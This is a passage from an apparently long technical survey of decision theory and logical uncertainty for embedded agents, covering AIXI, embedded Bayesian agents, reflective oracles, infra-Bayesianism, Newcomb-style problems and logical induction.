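Newcomb's problem is harder for a measure of this kind because the result can depend on when people are taught. If they learn to take one box before the predictor examines them, the predictor fills more boxes and the population gets richer. If they learn it afterwards, the boxes stay as they are and each person who leaves the $1,000 behind is $1,000 poorer. Anyone who uses the measure must therefore first choose whether to test a design, by teaching people before the predictor examines them, or an act, by teaching them afterwards.

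## The case for rebuilding decision theory from learning agents

Functional decision theory needs a graph of what depends on an agent's decision, and its critics asked where that graph comes from. One answer is that the agent should learn it. On this view, decision theory should begin with an agent that must learn from experience about a world that contains the agent itself and others that resemble or predict it. A decision rule is then judged by what agents who follow it come to believe and how they end up behaving.

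Two research programmes take this approach. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google researchers, extends the mathematical theory of ideal learners so that each learner also predicts its own actions. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replaces the learner's usual single probability distribution with a set of distributions. Both programmes start from an obstacle that Kosoy described to Filan in a 2021 interview. A learner has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each one must be simpler to compute than the learner itself. As a result, none of its hypotheses can include the whole learner.

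### How AIXI fails when it is part of the world

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, goes wrong by treating itself as outside the world, as Demski and Garrabrant's video game player does. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives simpler ones more weight, with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ for an environment whose shortest description is K bits long. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, and plans the actions with the highest expected reward.

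AIXI is too hard to compute to appear in any environment on its list, so if two AIXI agents meet, each faces an environment it never considered. This matters because the usual guarantee that a Bayesian learner's predictions converge to the truth requires a "grain of truth". Roughly, the learner must have given the true environment some positive probability at the start. More exactly, there must be a constant C above zero such that the learner gives every possible history at least C times the probability that the true environment gives it.

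An obvious remedy is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the result joint AIXI and test it in a very simple environment. The agent outputs a 0 or a 1 on each turn, and the environment returns the same digit. A person would soon notice the pattern, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some action sequences, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the whole run of matching digits shrinks to zero. With AIXI's ordinary predictor, that probability never falls below a fixed positive number.

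Joint AIXI assumes that its actions come from one of the programs on its list. After each action, it reweights all its hypotheses, including those about the environment, so actions that no program on the list would produce can make its other predictions unreliable.

The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that rescaling joint AIXI's predictions to sum to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment, though they doubt that this works for random ones. The result therefore shows that an embedded AIXI loses a guarantee, but does not show that it would behave badly.

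### Universes in place of environments

Meulemans and colleagues also have their agents predict their own actions, but they choose a list of hypotheses that includes worlds containing such agents. They call each hypothesis a universe. A universe λ assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as specifying what the agent will observe after each one, whereas an environment specifies only the observations.

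Let h be the history so far and w(λ | h) the agent's current weight on universe λ. When the agent takes action a, it updates that weight to

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

Here λ(a | h) is the probability of the action in universe λ, and ρ(a | h) is the average of this probability over all the universes the agent is considering. A universe gains weight if the agent was likely to take the action it just took in that universe. The agent then uses the new weights to predict its next observation, and updates them again after observing it.

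An action can change the agent's predictions both through its effects within each universe and as evidence about which universe the agent is in. Ordinary learners account only for the effects. The evidence matters when an agent's policy carries information about the rest of the world, for instance because several AI systems come from the same base model or two organisms share genes.

Meulemans and colleagues measure this link in a universe made up of policy π and environment ν as

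log [w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν))]

This quantity is zero if the agent regards the policy and the environment as independent. If it is zero in every universe, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian learner. An agent that favours simple universes always treats the policy and the environment as somewhat dependent, because a world with two copies of one program takes less space to describe than a world with two different programs.

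### Reflective oracles

Including such agents in their own list of hypotheses is difficult. Suppose two players each keep a list of policies the other might follow, and the first player's best policy is not on the second's list. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs and perhaps its best policy, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Adding that policy starts the cycle again.

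A reflective oracle breaks the cycle. It is an imaginary device that programs can consult, and it answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 on input h greater than p?", even when M consults the same oracle. This seems to allow a paradox. M could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then output 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no, which would make either answer wrong.

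Letting the oracle answer at random when the true probability is exactly p removes the contradiction. In this case it returns yes half the time, M outputs 1 half the time, and the answers are consistent. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that such oracles exist. An agent can use one to find its best policy, and a universe containing that agent is another program that consults the oracle, so it belongs on the list. Two such agents can predict each other, including each other's predictions, without an endless regress.

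No computer can run a true reflective oracle. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on an oracle's answers, but nobody can tell when they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter think this suggests a practical way to approximate AIXI, and that the approach may be underappreciated. They still call its unlimited need for computation a serious limitation, partly because it leaves unclear how such an agent would view self-improvement.

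Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a second kind of oracle exists, which answers questions only about the agent's own overall predictions. Unlike reflective oracles, it does not have to assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish. But all the agents that use it must start with the same beliefs, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

### Evidential reasoning and imperfect copies

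An embedded Bayesian agent evaluates each action using its predictions conditional on taking that action, so it follows evidential decision theory (EDT). Meulemans and colleagues could have built a causal version, which would update on observations but not on actions. They preferred the evidential version because it opens up new ways to cooperate, and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for causal interventions. They did not use functional decision theory because they considered it hard to formalise for sequences of decisions. The argument from cooperation will not persuade a causal decision theorist, who denies that cooperating with a copy is rational.

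An evidential agent can have reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma even if the other player is not an exact copy of it. Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the other player makes the same move as the agent with probability p, whichever move that is. Cooperating is worth 3 if the moves match and 0 if they don't. Defecting is worth 1 if they match and 5 if they don't.

EU(cooperate) = 3p
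EU(defect) = p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3p is greater than 5 − 4p, or when p is above 5/7 (about 71%). At 90%, the expected payoff is 2.7 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. The agent needs only a good enough reason to expect similar behaviour from the other player, not access to its code.

### Learning that the other player is a copy

Meulemans and colleagues show how an agent might acquire such a reason. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Neither knows at first whether the other is a copy or an unrelated player. The payoffs are now 3, 2, 1 and 0. Defecting gains 1 against an unrelated player, whatever that player does, but cooperating gains 1 against a copy, since both players get 2 instead of 1. An agent therefore cooperates once it thinks the other player is more likely than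 not to be a copy.

Let α be each agent's initial probability that the other is a copy, and let mₖ be the probability that a policy drawn at random from its prior would defect for k rounds against a defector. After k rounds of mutual defection, the copy hypothesis has a weight of α × mₖ. The rival hypothesis has a weight of (1 − α) × mₖ², because two separately drawn policies would both have had to defect. The copy hypothesis is ahead when

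α > (1 − α) × mₖ

As the rounds go by, mₖ falls, and identical behaviour becomes harder to explain as coincidence. If α is large enough, both agents eventually switch to cooperation and stay there.

If α is too small, the agents defect forever, because mₖ can never fall below the share of policies that always defect against a defector. Suppose that share is 5%. The agents eventually cooperate if α is above 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%, and never cooperate if it is lower. Two pairs of agents could start with nearly the same beliefs and have the same experiences, yet only one pair would learn to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, since a world with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents. Their reason comes from the prior rather than from anything the agents learn.

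Learning also fails to settle the dispute between evidential and causal reasoning. In another example, an ordinary Bayesian learner takes seriously the idea that its environment copies its actions. It learns to cooperate under the same condition on α, because it thinks its cooperation causes the other player's. That belief is false, since the players move at the same time, but the record of play never contradicts it.

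### Embedded equilibria

The main theorem concerns the equilibrium that such agents reach. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent follows the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs assign the correct probabilities to what actually happens. In the approximate version, an agent's probability for any event can differ from the true probability by at most ε.

Meulemans and colleagues consider a game that repeats forever, in which everyone sees all past moves and knows their own payoffs. They assume that every agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every possible history positive probability. Then for any ε above zero there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form such an approximate equilibrium. Securing the grain of truth takes most of the work. Once the agents have it, their predictions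 converge by a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, and they choose their best policies by definition.

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a similar result for ordinary Bayesian agents, whose play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs. Two copies that cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma are not in a Nash equilibrium, because either would gain by defecting if the other still cooperated. But they can be in a subjective embedded equilibrium, because each believes that if it defected, the other would turn out to have defected too.

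The theory's main weakness is its reliance on agents' beliefs about actions they don't take, since experience never tests those beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore defines a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents agree on what deviating from their policies would imply. Agents that start with identical beliefs approach such an equilibrium.

The weakness is severe when agents also have to learn what rewards they will get, as they do outside repeated games. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. For example, an agent that is sure any change of habit would be disastrous never changes, so it never finds out that it was wrong. The five-and-ten problem is self-fulfilling in the same way, except that a proof takes the place of the belief. More deliberate exploration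 could help, but nobody has yet worked out how to adapt the existing methods to embedded agents.

An agent can give every action a positive probability and still have unreasonable beliefs about unusual actions. Once it has learned its own habits, it thinks it could break them only if one of its odder hypotheses is true. That hypothesis might be that its hardware has failed, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example of the agent and the cosmic rays.

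### The smoking lesion

Because embedded Bayesian agents reason evidentially, they face the standard objection to EDT, the smoking lesion problem. Suppose that 20% of people have a lesion that always causes cancer. Among those with the lesion, 80% smoke, and among everyone else, 20% do. Half of all smokers then have the lesion, compared with about 6% of non-smokers. If smoking is worth 10 units and cancer is worth −100, an EDT agent values smoking at 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining at about −6. It therefore abstains because smoking is evidence of the lesion, even though smoking is harmless.

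Defenders of EDT usually reply that the agent knows more than this, an argument philosophers call the tickle defence. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them an urge, the agent can notice the urge before it decides. Suppose that half of the people with the urge have the lesion. The urge is already evidence of the lesion and smoking adds no more, so the agent's chance of having the lesion is 50% whatever it does. Smoking is then worth −40 and abstaining −50, so the agent smokes.

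Under the update rule for embedded agents, the defence works if the lesion acts only through feelings that are already part of the agent's history. The action is then equally likely in every universe the agent still considers possible, so it leaves their weights unchanged. If the lesion also influences the choice in ways the agent cannot observe, the action remains evidence of the lesion, and the agent abstains. People who think smoking is the right choice even then will see this as a design fault that no amount of learning would fix.

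### Beliefs as sets of distributions

Meulemans and colleagues expand the set of hypotheses until it includes the true one. Kosoy's programme, infra-Bayesianism, is meant to provide guarantees that hold even if the set never includes the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out the theory in a series of posts from 2020.

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open, as in "every second digit will be 0." Such a hypothesis corresponds to the set of all probability distributions that fit the description, with no probabilities assigned to the distributions themselves. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected result across the set and chooses the policy with the highest score. If the world fits the description, the agent can expect a result at least as good as that score. It can still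 use ordinary probabilities wherever it has them.

A pessimist of this kind can easily contradict its own plans. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins $1 if the ball is yellow or the colour it bet on, which can be red or blue. Before the draw, a bet on red has at least a ⅓ chance of winning and a bet on blue has exactly a ⅔ chance, so the agent plans to bet on blue. Before it bets, it learns that the ball is not yellow. If it simply updates every distribution in its set, the worst-case chance of winning is still ⅓ for red but is now 0 for blue, because there may be no blue balls, so it switches to red.

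Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by keeping track of value in the branches that observation has ruled out. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe each member of the set as a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. It gives a payoff function f the value

λ × E_μ[f] + b

When an observation rules out some histories, the expected payoff from those histories is added to b. In the urn example, each distribution's b includes the payoff from its share of yellow balls. The worst case for red remains ⅓ and the value of blue remains ⅔, so the agent sticks to its plan. This resembles updateless decision theory, in which agents also take account of outcomes that did not happen.

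AIXI already contains a little of this pessimism. Some programs on its list stop producing output, so its probabilities can add up to less than 1. One interpretation treats the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that total ignorance is an equally natural interpretation, which turns AIXI's beliefs into a set of distributions. They show that AIXI's standard way of valuing policies is a special case of a method from the theory of such sets.

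### Newcomb's problem for a pessimist

Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this sort, including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. Pessimism alone would not solve Newcomb's problem. If an agent knows only that the opaque box may be full or empty, the worst case is $0 for taking only that box and $1,000 for taking both, so it takes both.

The theory adds the Nirvana trick. Each hypothesis includes what the predictor expected, and the agent assigns an infinite reward to any outcome in which it proves a perfect predictor wrong. Because the agent considers only worst cases, it ignores these outcomes, and the impossible combinations of prediction and action don't affect its choice.

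| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | ∞ | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes both boxes | ∞ | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The trick works only if the agent can prove the prediction wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in one only if it expects the agent to take just that box on seeing the money. An agent with that policy must still consider the hypothesis that the predictor expected it to take both. In that case the box is empty, and the agent cannot show what it would have done with a full one. The hypothesis therefore never yields the infinite reward that would rule it out, and the worst case is as bad as if the agent would take both boxes. A small chance that the predictor fills the box regardless would solve this, because the agent would then sometimes see the money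 and prove the prediction wrong.

Standard reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, does badly in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's policy, which may choose at random between taking one box and taking both. The opaque box is then equally likely to be full whichever choice the agent happens to make. Taking both always has the higher average reward, so a learner that compares the averages drifts towards it, and the predictor stops filling the opaque box. James Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that learners of this type can settle only on policies that look best to an agent already following them, and taking one box is not such a policy.

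Aryal and colleagues gave an infra-Bayesian agent a small version of the problem, with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the agent takes one box with probability r and the predictor's accuracy is q, the predictor expects one box with probability r(2q − 1) + (1 − q). The expected reward is therefore

10 × [r(2q − 1) + (1 − q)] + (1 − r)

This rises with r when q is above 0.55 and falls when q is below it. The agent chose the best policy at every level of accuracy tested, with results averaged over 1,000 episodes. It also did so in other games with predictors, including some that require a random choice.

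An EDT agent would also take one box here, but Aryal and colleagues say that only their agent does so "for the correct reason", because EDT misreads the causal structure and can go wrong in similar cases. However, they had given their agent this structure. It knew the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and that the predictor responds to policies, so it had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against. Any agent that maximised the expected reward above would have behaved identically. The same agent would presumably smoke in the smoking lesion problem if its designers told it that lesions do not respond to policies. The experiment shows the value of choosing policies, but it does not show whether an agent could discover for itself which parts of the world respond to them.

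### What pessimism costs

The other three experiments by Aryal and colleagues use bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a slot machine. In the first, the infra-Bayesian agent had only one distribution in its set and made exactly the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent, which confirmed that the Bayesian method is a special case of the infra-Bayesian one.

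In the second, the chance of a reward could change every round, perhaps under an adversary's control, but it stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it got 0.3 less per round than the first arm would have given. A Bayesian agent whose prior favoured the first arm could get 0.5 less per round than the second arm would have given, but one with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also have chosen the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second arm however often the first did better, which is sensible against an adversary but wasteful otherwise.

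In the last experiment, the agents had to learn which of two arms was better. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent had no such probability and prepared for the worse case. Regret is how much less expected reward an agent gets than one that knows everything about its world.

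| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Agent's prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Pessimism protected the agent from a disastrous prior, but in mostly safe worlds its regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. Each time the agent chooses the worse arm in a safe world, it adds 0.4 to its regret, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such choices. The agent gave up almost all the benefit of the better arm to avoid a trap that was rarely present.

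The Bayesian agent that failed had a prior that was wrong by a factor of 99. The regret figures imply that each use of a trapped arm lost 9.6 on average, while using the better arm in a safe world gained 0.4. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would therefore avoid that arm whenever it put the chance of a trap above 4%. Most priors that gave traps a non-negligible probability would have protected the agent nearly as well.

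Designers who use worst-case choice must also still decide which possibilities belong in the set, and one bad enough possibility can dominate every decision. In the second experiment, lowering the bottom of the second arm's range from 0.4 to 0.2 would have made the agent choose the first arm forever. Aryal and colleagues have so far built agents only for one-step decisions with a small number of hypotheses, and their agents' regret can still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

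## Is there a sound theory of logical uncertainty?

An agent that learns about its world still has to guess the results of calculations it has not finished. Logical induction is the most developed account so far of what makes such guesses reliable. It sets a standard for beliefs about mathematics that a computer program can provably meet, and beliefs that meet it have many good properties. But it guarantees most of these properties only in the long run, and nobody knows how long they take to appear.

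### Probabilities for sentences

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman defined coherence for probabilities over the sentences of a formal language. If the probabilities are coherent, every provable sentence has probability 1 and every refutable sentence has probability 0. If two sentences provably cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. No real reasoner has coherent beliefs about arithmetic, because that would require knowing every theorem. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues therefore treat coherence as something a reasoner should approach as it gets more time to think.

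Gaifman also proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true general claim should approach certainty about it. The corresponding rule for probabilities is

P(some number has property F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(at least one of 0, 1, …, n has property F)

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that this rule is too strong for arithmetic. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is true. A calculation can prove each instance, so the probability of an exception among the first n cases is 0 for every n. By the rule, the probability of any exception at all is also 0, and the conjecture has probability 1 whether or not anyone can prove it. Applying the same reasoning to increasingly complicated sentences gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability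 0. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true sentences, so no such formula can define these probabilities, and no program can approximate them even with unlimited time.

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), by Marcus Hutter and several colleagues, proposed a prior that runs into this limit. The prior was meant to generalise as Gaifman asked and to give no claim a probability of 0 or 1 without a proof or disproof. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed at a workshop in July 2013 that no program can approximate probabilities with both features, even if they are coherent only in a weak sense. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), if a program becomes confident of every true claim of the form "every number has property F", it will give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true claims of the form "for every x there is a y".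 The twin prime conjecture has the second form, since it states that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

Designers therefore have to give something up, and Mercier and colleagues drop Gaifman's rule and keep coherence. Their construction goes through all the sentences in order, adding each one to a list unless it contradicts those already there, in which case it adds the negation. Mixing several such lists gives probabilities between 0 and 1. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on these probabilities, but it can never compute how far off a guess is or in which direction. Mercier and colleagues consider this useless for finite beings. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually know something about how fast their methods converge.

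Whoever chooses the proofs a reasoner updates on can also manipulate its beliefs. Suppose that A and B seem unrelated and each has probability 1/2. A proof that A implies B rules out the case in which A is true and B is false, which had probability 1/4. A's probability falls to 1/3, and B's rises to 2/3. Proving that A implies two more unrelated claims, each with probability 1/2, lowers A's probability to 1/5 and then 1/9. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses this effect to show that someone who reveals only selected proofs can push a sentence's probability arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a prior by Sam Eisenstat that resists such manipulation and still converges to coherent beliefs.

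Even so, convergence is a weak requirement. A program could meet it by giving every sentence probability 0 and switching to 1 when it finds a proof. It would eventually be right about every theorem, but it would be useless for anything not yet proved. When asked for a quick guess, a sensible reasoner says about 25% if the answer to similar questions has been yes a quarter of the time.

### Beliefs as market prices

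Garrabrant and colleagues interpret a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives a sentence probability 0.75 will buy or sell shares in it at 75 cents. Every day a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the reasoner posts new prices. On day n the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

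Traders are computer programs that try to profit from bad prices. A trader's computing time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders can depend on prices up to and including that day's, but they must vary continuously with those prices, so a tiny price change cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Traders can make money even on sentences that the prover never proves or disproves. Suppose the prover has shown that at least one of φ and ψ is true, but no proof of either one exists. A trader who buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents spends $5 on shares that are worth at least $10. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's position in every "world" (an assignment of true or false to each sentence) that the proved sentences don't rule out.

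A trader exploits the market if the value of its position can rise without limit but never falls below some fixed amount in any world not yet ruled out. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, a trader can buy one share a day. It risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day forever. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it, and a reasoner whose prices satisfy the criterion is a logical inductor.

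The criterion weakens a requirement used in a standard argument for the laws of probability. The requirement is that a rational person's betting odds should never allow a bookmaker to guarantee a profit. But a bookmaker who knows even one logical fact that the person doesn't can guarantee a profit, so meeting the requirement takes logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that the reasoner avoid unlimited losses to efficient bookmakers.

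### An example with the digits of π

Suppose that for each n there is a claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, and that the digit's position grows so quickly with n that the prover settles the claim only long after day n. Suppose also that 10% of these claims are true, and that no efficient method can pick out an infinite sequence of them with a different share of truths. If the market prices each claim at $0.30, a trader that sells one share in each receives $0.30 per share and pays out $1 on the 10% that are true, for an average gain of $0.30 − $0.10 = $0.20 a share.

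The trader must also limit its risk. An unsettled claim might turn out to be true, in which case the trader would lose 70 cents on the share. If the trader sold a share every day, unsettled shares would pile up and its possible losses would grow without limit, so it waits for the prover to settle earlier claims before it sells more. Its profits can then grow without limit while its risk stays bounded, so a market that kept returning to 0.30 would fail the criterion.

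Sellers can also exploit a market whose prices keep returning to a fixed margin above 0.10, and buyers can exploit prices that are too low. The price that a logical inductor gives the nth claim on day n therefore approaches 0.10. When the prover finally reaches a particular claim, that claim's price moves to 0 or 1.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day their program does the following:

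1. It runs the first n traders from a numbered list of all efficient traders. To make the list, it pairs every possible program with every possible time limit. A program that overruns its limit places no orders that day.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. Each copy scales down its orders so that it cannot lose more than its budget in any open world.
3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too.
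4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever the world is like. Over all days, these gains add up to no more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so the combined trader never exploits the market.

The search in the last step succeeds because orders vary continuously with prices. One can adjust prices by raising the price of whatever the combined trader buys and lowering the price of whatever it sells, keeping every price between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this adjustment leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The program tries sets of fractions until it finds one that is close enough.

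As a simplified example, suppose only two traders trade on one of the claims about π. At price p, a sceptical trader buys 3 × (0.10 − p) shares and a credulous one buys 0.50 − p, where a negative number means a sale. Together they buy 0.80 − 4p shares, which is zero at a price of 0.20. The sceptical trader then sells 0.3 of a share to the credulous one, which pays twice what such shares are worth on average. If this continues, the credulous trader's copies run out of money, starting with those that have the smallest budgets. Its influence shrinks, and the price moves towards 0.10.

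### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that they and earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to have two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. That is good evidence that the criterion captures something important about reasoning, since they didn't have to add the other ten separately.

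The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 20 cents each time. The final prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense. This result holds for any computable order of proofs, so choosing which proofs arrive first cannot make a price swing forever, although it might still move the price a long way before it settles.

A logical inductor also learns patterns before the prover can confirm them. If some program can efficiently list a sequence of theorems, even without their proofs, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, however long its proof is. Suppose that a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For large enough n, the inductor's day-n price for the claim that the nth input gives one of those three outputs is close to 1, even if the prover needs far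 longer to run the program. The prices of the three possible outputs also add up to about 1 before the inductor can determine which is right. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who in their telling came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

Calibration means that claims with a probability of 80% are true about 80% of the time. Logical inductors achieve this in the long run for any efficiently generated list of claims that the prover will eventually prove or disprove, provided that the share of true claims among those assigned about 80% converges. That share may never converge. Suppose the claims come in groups, each ten times as large as the last, and every claim in a group is true or false depending on the same unpredictable digit of π, with a different digit for each group. A probability of 50% is right for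 each claim. But each group, once complete, makes up about 90% of the claims so far, so the share of true claims keeps swinging between roughly 90% or more and 10% or less. On such lists a logical inductor can look badly calibrated most of the time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result for claims spaced far enough apart that the inductor can learn how earlier ones turned out before it assigns a probability to the next. On those claims, its average error approaches zero.

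Logical inductors trust their own future beliefs too. Today's price approaches the average price that the inductor expects on a later day, so it does not expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. Roughly speaking, it also satisfies

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p, with an error that shrinks over time

A logical inductor trusts its own future beliefs. If it assumes that it will later give a claim a probability above 95%, it now gives that claim a probability of about 95% or more. Löb's theorem prevents a consistent system that relies on proof from trusting itself in the corresponding way. Whether a logical inductor can also trust other agents like this is a separate question.

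The trust has to be slightly imprecise because some sentences refer to the reasoner's own beliefs. One example is "on day n, the price of this sentence will be below 0.80". If the price is below 0.80, the sentence is true and its share is underpriced; otherwise the sentence is false and the share is worthless. As n grows, a logical inductor's price for such a sentence on day n approaches 0.80, so closely that efficient traders cannot tell which side it will fall on. An exact report of the later price would reveal whether the sentence is true, so the self-trust theorem gives the earlier inductor only an approximate report.

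Logical inductors lack the property Gaifman wanted. They never become certain of a true general claim that the prover's theory cannot prove, such as the theory's own consistency. But for any computable function f, however quickly it grows, a logical inductor learns to expect that no contradiction has a proof of f(n) or fewer symbols. This makes the loss less serious for a reasoner that will only ever meet proofs of limited length.

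### How long the long run is

A decade later, *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as "one answer" to the question of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. The inventors of logical induction, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, list several drawbacks in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). The algorithm wastes resources, and its good properties hold only in the limit or after an unknown delay. It does not make decisions, and it is unclear whether it has sensible beliefs about impossible suppositions or makes good use of old evidence.

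The delay is the most serious of these for anyone who wants to rely on a particular belief. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Someone could set every price to zero for the first trillion days, and the reasoner would still satisfy the criterion. Satisfying the criterion therefore implies nothing about how good a reasoner's beliefs are on a given day. Their own algorithm is more sensible than that, but they call its running time "abysmal", and no program can calculate how long it takes to learn a pattern.

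Mercier and colleagues' complaint about limits partly applies to logical inductors. A program can approach a logical inductor's final beliefs but cannot determine how close it is. It can compute the inductor's daily prices exactly, and the theorems about learning patterns concern those prices. But if a theorem guarantees only that a price will eventually be within 1% of the right value, a user cannot tell from it whether the price is within 1% now.

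Restricting the traders to faster programs would reduce the computation the algorithm needs, but the algorithm would then miss more patterns. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also points out that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a task, and no upper limit on what a reasoner with given resources can do. Such a limit would matter for safety because people who want to contain an AI system would like to know what it cannot work out.

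Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can run but which has the same basic structure as many practical methods for combining forecasts. They hope that designers can relate practical shortcuts to an ideal that provably behaves well. That hope is reasonable, but someone would still have to do the hardest part, which is to show how far a given shortcut departs from the ideal.

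### From beliefs to decisions

A logical inductor has no goals, takes no actions, and cannot choose which claims to work on. Someone who wants its probability for Goldbach's conjecture has no way to make it prioritize relevant claims. Adding a rule such as "take the option with the highest expected utility" would not be enough to make it choose well, because an agent learns little about the results of options it never takes.

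*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a theory of decision-making that does not require agents to be logically omniscient. It replaces traders with hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and predict the reward for taking it. A bounded rational inductive agent tests every hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommendations yield the high rewards predicted. The agent learns what an option is worth by taking it.

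This avoids the failure in the five-and-ten problem, where an agent takes $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 bill would bring it nothing. One hypothesis recommends taking the $10 bill and predicts a reward of $10. An agent that faces the choice repeatedly has to test that recommendation, and then finds that the prediction was correct.

Oesterheld and colleagues also study several such agents playing against one another and prove a folk theorem about the strategies they can converge to. In game theory, folk theorems usually show that repeated play can lead to a wide range of outcomes, so a theorem of this kind does not predict what the agents will do.

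The weakness of this approach is that it relies on experiment. An agent that tests every hypothesis infinitely often must survive its tests and keep facing similar choices. This works for bets on the digits of π, but not when a single bad test could do irreversible damage.

### Impossible suppositions and old evidence

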